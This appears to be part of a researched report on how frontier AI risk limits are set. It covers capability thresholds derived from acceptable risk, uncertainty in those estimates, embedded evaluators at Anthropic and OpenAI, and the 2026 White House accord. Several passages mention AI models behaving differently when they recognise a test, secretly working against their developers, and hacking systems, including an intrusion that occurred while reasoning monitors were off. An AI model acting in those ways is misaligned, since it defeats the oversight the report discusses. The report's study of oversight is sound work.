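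The work of setting the limit can be divided among these candidates. Governments should decide how much risk to accept, after consulting the public, because that is a question of values. Developers and evaluators are better placed to answer the technical question of which abilities would create that much risk. The method proposed by Koessler and colleagues, outlined in the first section, allows this division.

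### From an acceptable risk to a capability threshold

Suppose a regulator is worried about a cyberattack that causes a large blackout and $20 billion of damage. The numbers in this example are invented.

The regulator first estimates the baseline, the risk without the new model. If 20 groups attempt such an attack each year and each has a 0.1% chance of success, the probability of a blackout is about 2% a year. The expected damage is 2% of $20 billion, or $400 million a year.

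It then sets the risk threshold, which allows the new model to add no more than 0.1 percentage points to the yearly probability, equivalent to $20 million of expected damage. Koessler and colleagues recommend stating the increase in absolute terms because a relative increase can mislead. They point out that 5% more deaths from heart attacks would be far worse than 5% more deaths from shark attacks.

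The next step is a risk model, which describes how the AI model's abilities could lead to the harm. A very simple one is:

added probability ≈ number of groups × share that get past the safeguards × increase in each group's chance of success

If 10% of the 20 groups get past the safeguards, two groups a year can use the model for an attack. To keep the added probability within 0.1 percentage points, the model may increase each group's chance of success by at most 0.05 points, from 0.1% to 0.15%.

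Finally, the developer has to find out which abilities would have that effect. It might run tests on a practice power network and ask experts what the results mean for a real attack.

| What the model can do in tests | Each group's chance of success with the model | Added probability per year | Added expected damage per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers technical questions | 0.11% | 0.02 points | $4 million |
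| Carries out single steps when an expert directs it | 0.14% | 0.08 points | $16 million |
| Completes the whole attack alone | 0.4% | 0.6 points | $120 million |

The capability threshold belongs between the second and third rows. A careful developer would place it close to the second row, to leave a safety margin. The same calculation shows how effective the safeguards must be for a model above the threshold. For the model in the third row, they would have to stop about 98.3% of the groups instead of 90%.

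### How uncertainty can swamp the limit

Nobody knows these numbers precisely. If each of the three factors for the second model could be four times too high or too low, there could be 5 to 80 groups, between 2.5% and 40% of them could get past the safeguards, and each group's chance of success could rise by 0.01 to 0.16 points. The model then adds about 0.001 points if all three factors are at their lowest and about 5 points if all three are at their highest.

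Such extremes are unlikely, because independent errors partly cancel out. If we combine the three ranges on a logarithmic scale, the overall estimate could be wrong by a factor of:

4^√3 ≈ 11

The added probability is then between about 0.007 and 0.9 points. The limit of 0.1 is well inside this range, so the calculation can't show whether the model is acceptable. One honest team might estimate 0.03 and release the model, while another estimates 0.3 and holds it back. Doubling or halving the regulator's limit would probably matter less than which team made the estimate.

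For this reason, Koessler and colleagues think risk thresholds should inform decisions for now but not determine them. They also suggest asking separate assessors to estimate different steps, which makes it harder for anyone to steer the result. In this example, neither the developer nor the government could make a good estimate alone, but an intelligence agency could estimate the number of groups, outside testers could attack the safeguards, and the developer could measure how much the model helps.

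The total risk a regulator allows also depends on how it divides up the risks. If it allowed 0.1 points for blackouts and another 0.1 points for each of nine other kinds of attack, the total allowance would be ten times as large. Koessler and colleagues give the example of US rocket launches, which used to have separate limits of 30 in a million each for explosive debris, toxic release and blast. The US later replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million, about the same as the three combined.

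Koessler and colleagues warn that if companies' baselines include the models they expect their competitors to release, each company could behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

### The comparison with nuclear power and aviation

Nuclear power and aviation have precise limits, but their example may not show how to solve these problems for AI. At the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, UK AISI and the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, invited people from both industries to discuss thresholds with AI developers and other experts. The OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI: Insights from the AI Action Summit* reports that participants warned against relying on comparisons with these industries. Frontier AI systems are new and constantly changing, so there is little data on past incidents. They are also general-purpose, which makes it hard to foresee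 all the ways they could cause harm.

Some participants objected that nuclear power was also new when people began to discuss thresholds for it. This is a good reason to start the discussion early, but the data are still missing. Under the rule of three from an earlier section, engineers would need about three billion flight-hours without a catastrophic failure to demonstrate a rate of one in a billion by observation alone. Instead, they test parts, whose failure rates they can measure, and calculate how the failures could combine. Nobody can yet divide an AI model into parts in this way, and a model, unlike an engine, may behave differently because it recognises a test.

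The older industries don't agree on a single acceptable level either. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey of limits for accidents that kill 1,000 people. British authorities accepted a yearly probability of one in a million for the transport of dangerous substances, while Swiss authorities set the limit for fixed installations and tunnels at one in 100 billion, which is 100,000 times as strict. Participants in the OECD discussion noted that precise numbers can hide value judgements like these.

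AI regulators can still borrow some of the structure. Many industries set two limits on risk. Risk above the higher limit is unacceptable whatever the benefits. Between the two limits, the operator must keep reducing the risk until further measures would cost grossly more than they are worth. This approach would suit AI quite well because it requires companies to keep improving their safeguards even when nobody can say exactly how large the risk is.

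### Evaluators who work inside the companies

The first step in Amodei's September 2026 proposal was for every frontier developer to give a team of outside evaluators permanent access similar to an employee's. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed and promised his company would do the same.

METR, an outside evaluator, said in *Clarifying METR's auditing role* that it had worked with developers only informally and did not yet have formal access arrangements. By early 2026, according to its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were letting it study their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning.

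Anthropic has gone furthest since then. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that in October the company gave six METR researchers company laptops, office space and the same internal tools as its own risk assessors. Anthropic's staff can talk to them as they would to colleagues, except about customer data, legally privileged information and the design of the models. METR doesn't need Anthropic's permission to publish its findings. Anthropic can require it to remove information in a few categories defined in advance, but METR can then say publicly whether it thinks the removal was justified.

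Anthropic's other choice of evaluator is weaker. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic named the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay for the work itself. Anthropic and Accenture also run a joint business group. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't do other significant business with the developers they assess.

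OpenAI announced its agreements with four organisations on 16 November. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, gives the terms:

| Assessor | What it will examine | Main restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Four months, and it can publish what employees say only if OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
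| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One training run, with a broader study of monitoring not yet fully agreed |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, and it can't publish results about models that only OpenAI uses |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

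This is much less than Altman promised. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI can often approve the teams' members and choose which staff they speak to. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx points out that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages. Mowshowitz adds that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its safety commitments, and checking this is, in his view, the main purpose of an embedded evaluator.

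OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time. OpenAI is right about the lack of standards, but Anthropic's agreement with METR shows that a company can offer more without waiting for them. These projects could still find serious problems. Apollo can report when OpenAI refuses to confirm something, and OpenAI can't remove a finding just because it is unfavourable.

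Neither company has given up control of its limits. Amodei describes the evaluators' job as checking whether a company follows its stated practices. Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators place examiners inside the largest banks. But those examiners work for a government and can apply rules the bank didn't write. METR has no such rules, and Anthropic could end the voluntary arrangement.

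Evaluators may still influence the limits indirectly. Apollo will assess, among other claims, the claim that OpenAI could detect a model's reasoning about working against the company, which doesn't specify a detection rate. If Apollo finds that monitors catch 95% of such reasoning, it will have to decide whether that is enough, and OpenAI may find it hard to defend a lower standard afterwards. Evaluators who can publish unfavourable findings also make it riskier for a company to weaken a limit quietly.

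### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It is one page long and not legally enforceable. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* reports that Trump called it "morally binding", and that the heads of Microsoft and several other companies attended the meeting without signing.

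The signatories agreed to four layers of control. Each company will monitor its models during training and use, and an internal team will check that the monitoring works. An outside auditor or evaluator will also check the monitoring, and an independent committee of the board will oversee the results. The companies also agreed to prevent their models from hacking or entering computer systems in unintended ways.

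According to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, the auditor's task is to assess whether the controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what is intended. Before the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI had deliberately left its reasoning monitors off for the test, so an auditor who only checked whether the controls worked as planned might have found nothing wrong. A stricter auditor could have pointed to the promise to prevent unintended hacking, but the accord sets no standard for how well a company must do this.

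Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord creates no common government-appointed auditor and specifies no single testing method. The signatories will meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. If they agreed on a shared threshold, an industry group would set the limit instead of individual developers. So far the accord has only added people who check, and developers still set their own limits. The accord mentions that its measures could later become law.

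The federal government hasn't proposed a limit of its own. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the accord as corporate self-policing. Trump has since created a group of officials called the Super Intelligence Force, which must report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days. If that period runs from the group's announcement on 4 October, the report is due at the beginning of February 2027.

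Two months after the signing, much of the accord had not yet been put into practice. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, officials and the companies met on 3 December to agree on dates. By 31 December 2026, the companies are to form their internal teams, hire outside auditors and announce how they will introduce their internal controls. By 31 January 2027, they are to put minimum internal standards for those controls in place, and they aim to have a board committee review compliance. OpenAI had already presented its November agreements as part of its commitments under the accord. Other companies could meet the deadline for hiring auditors a month before they have any minimum standards to audit against.
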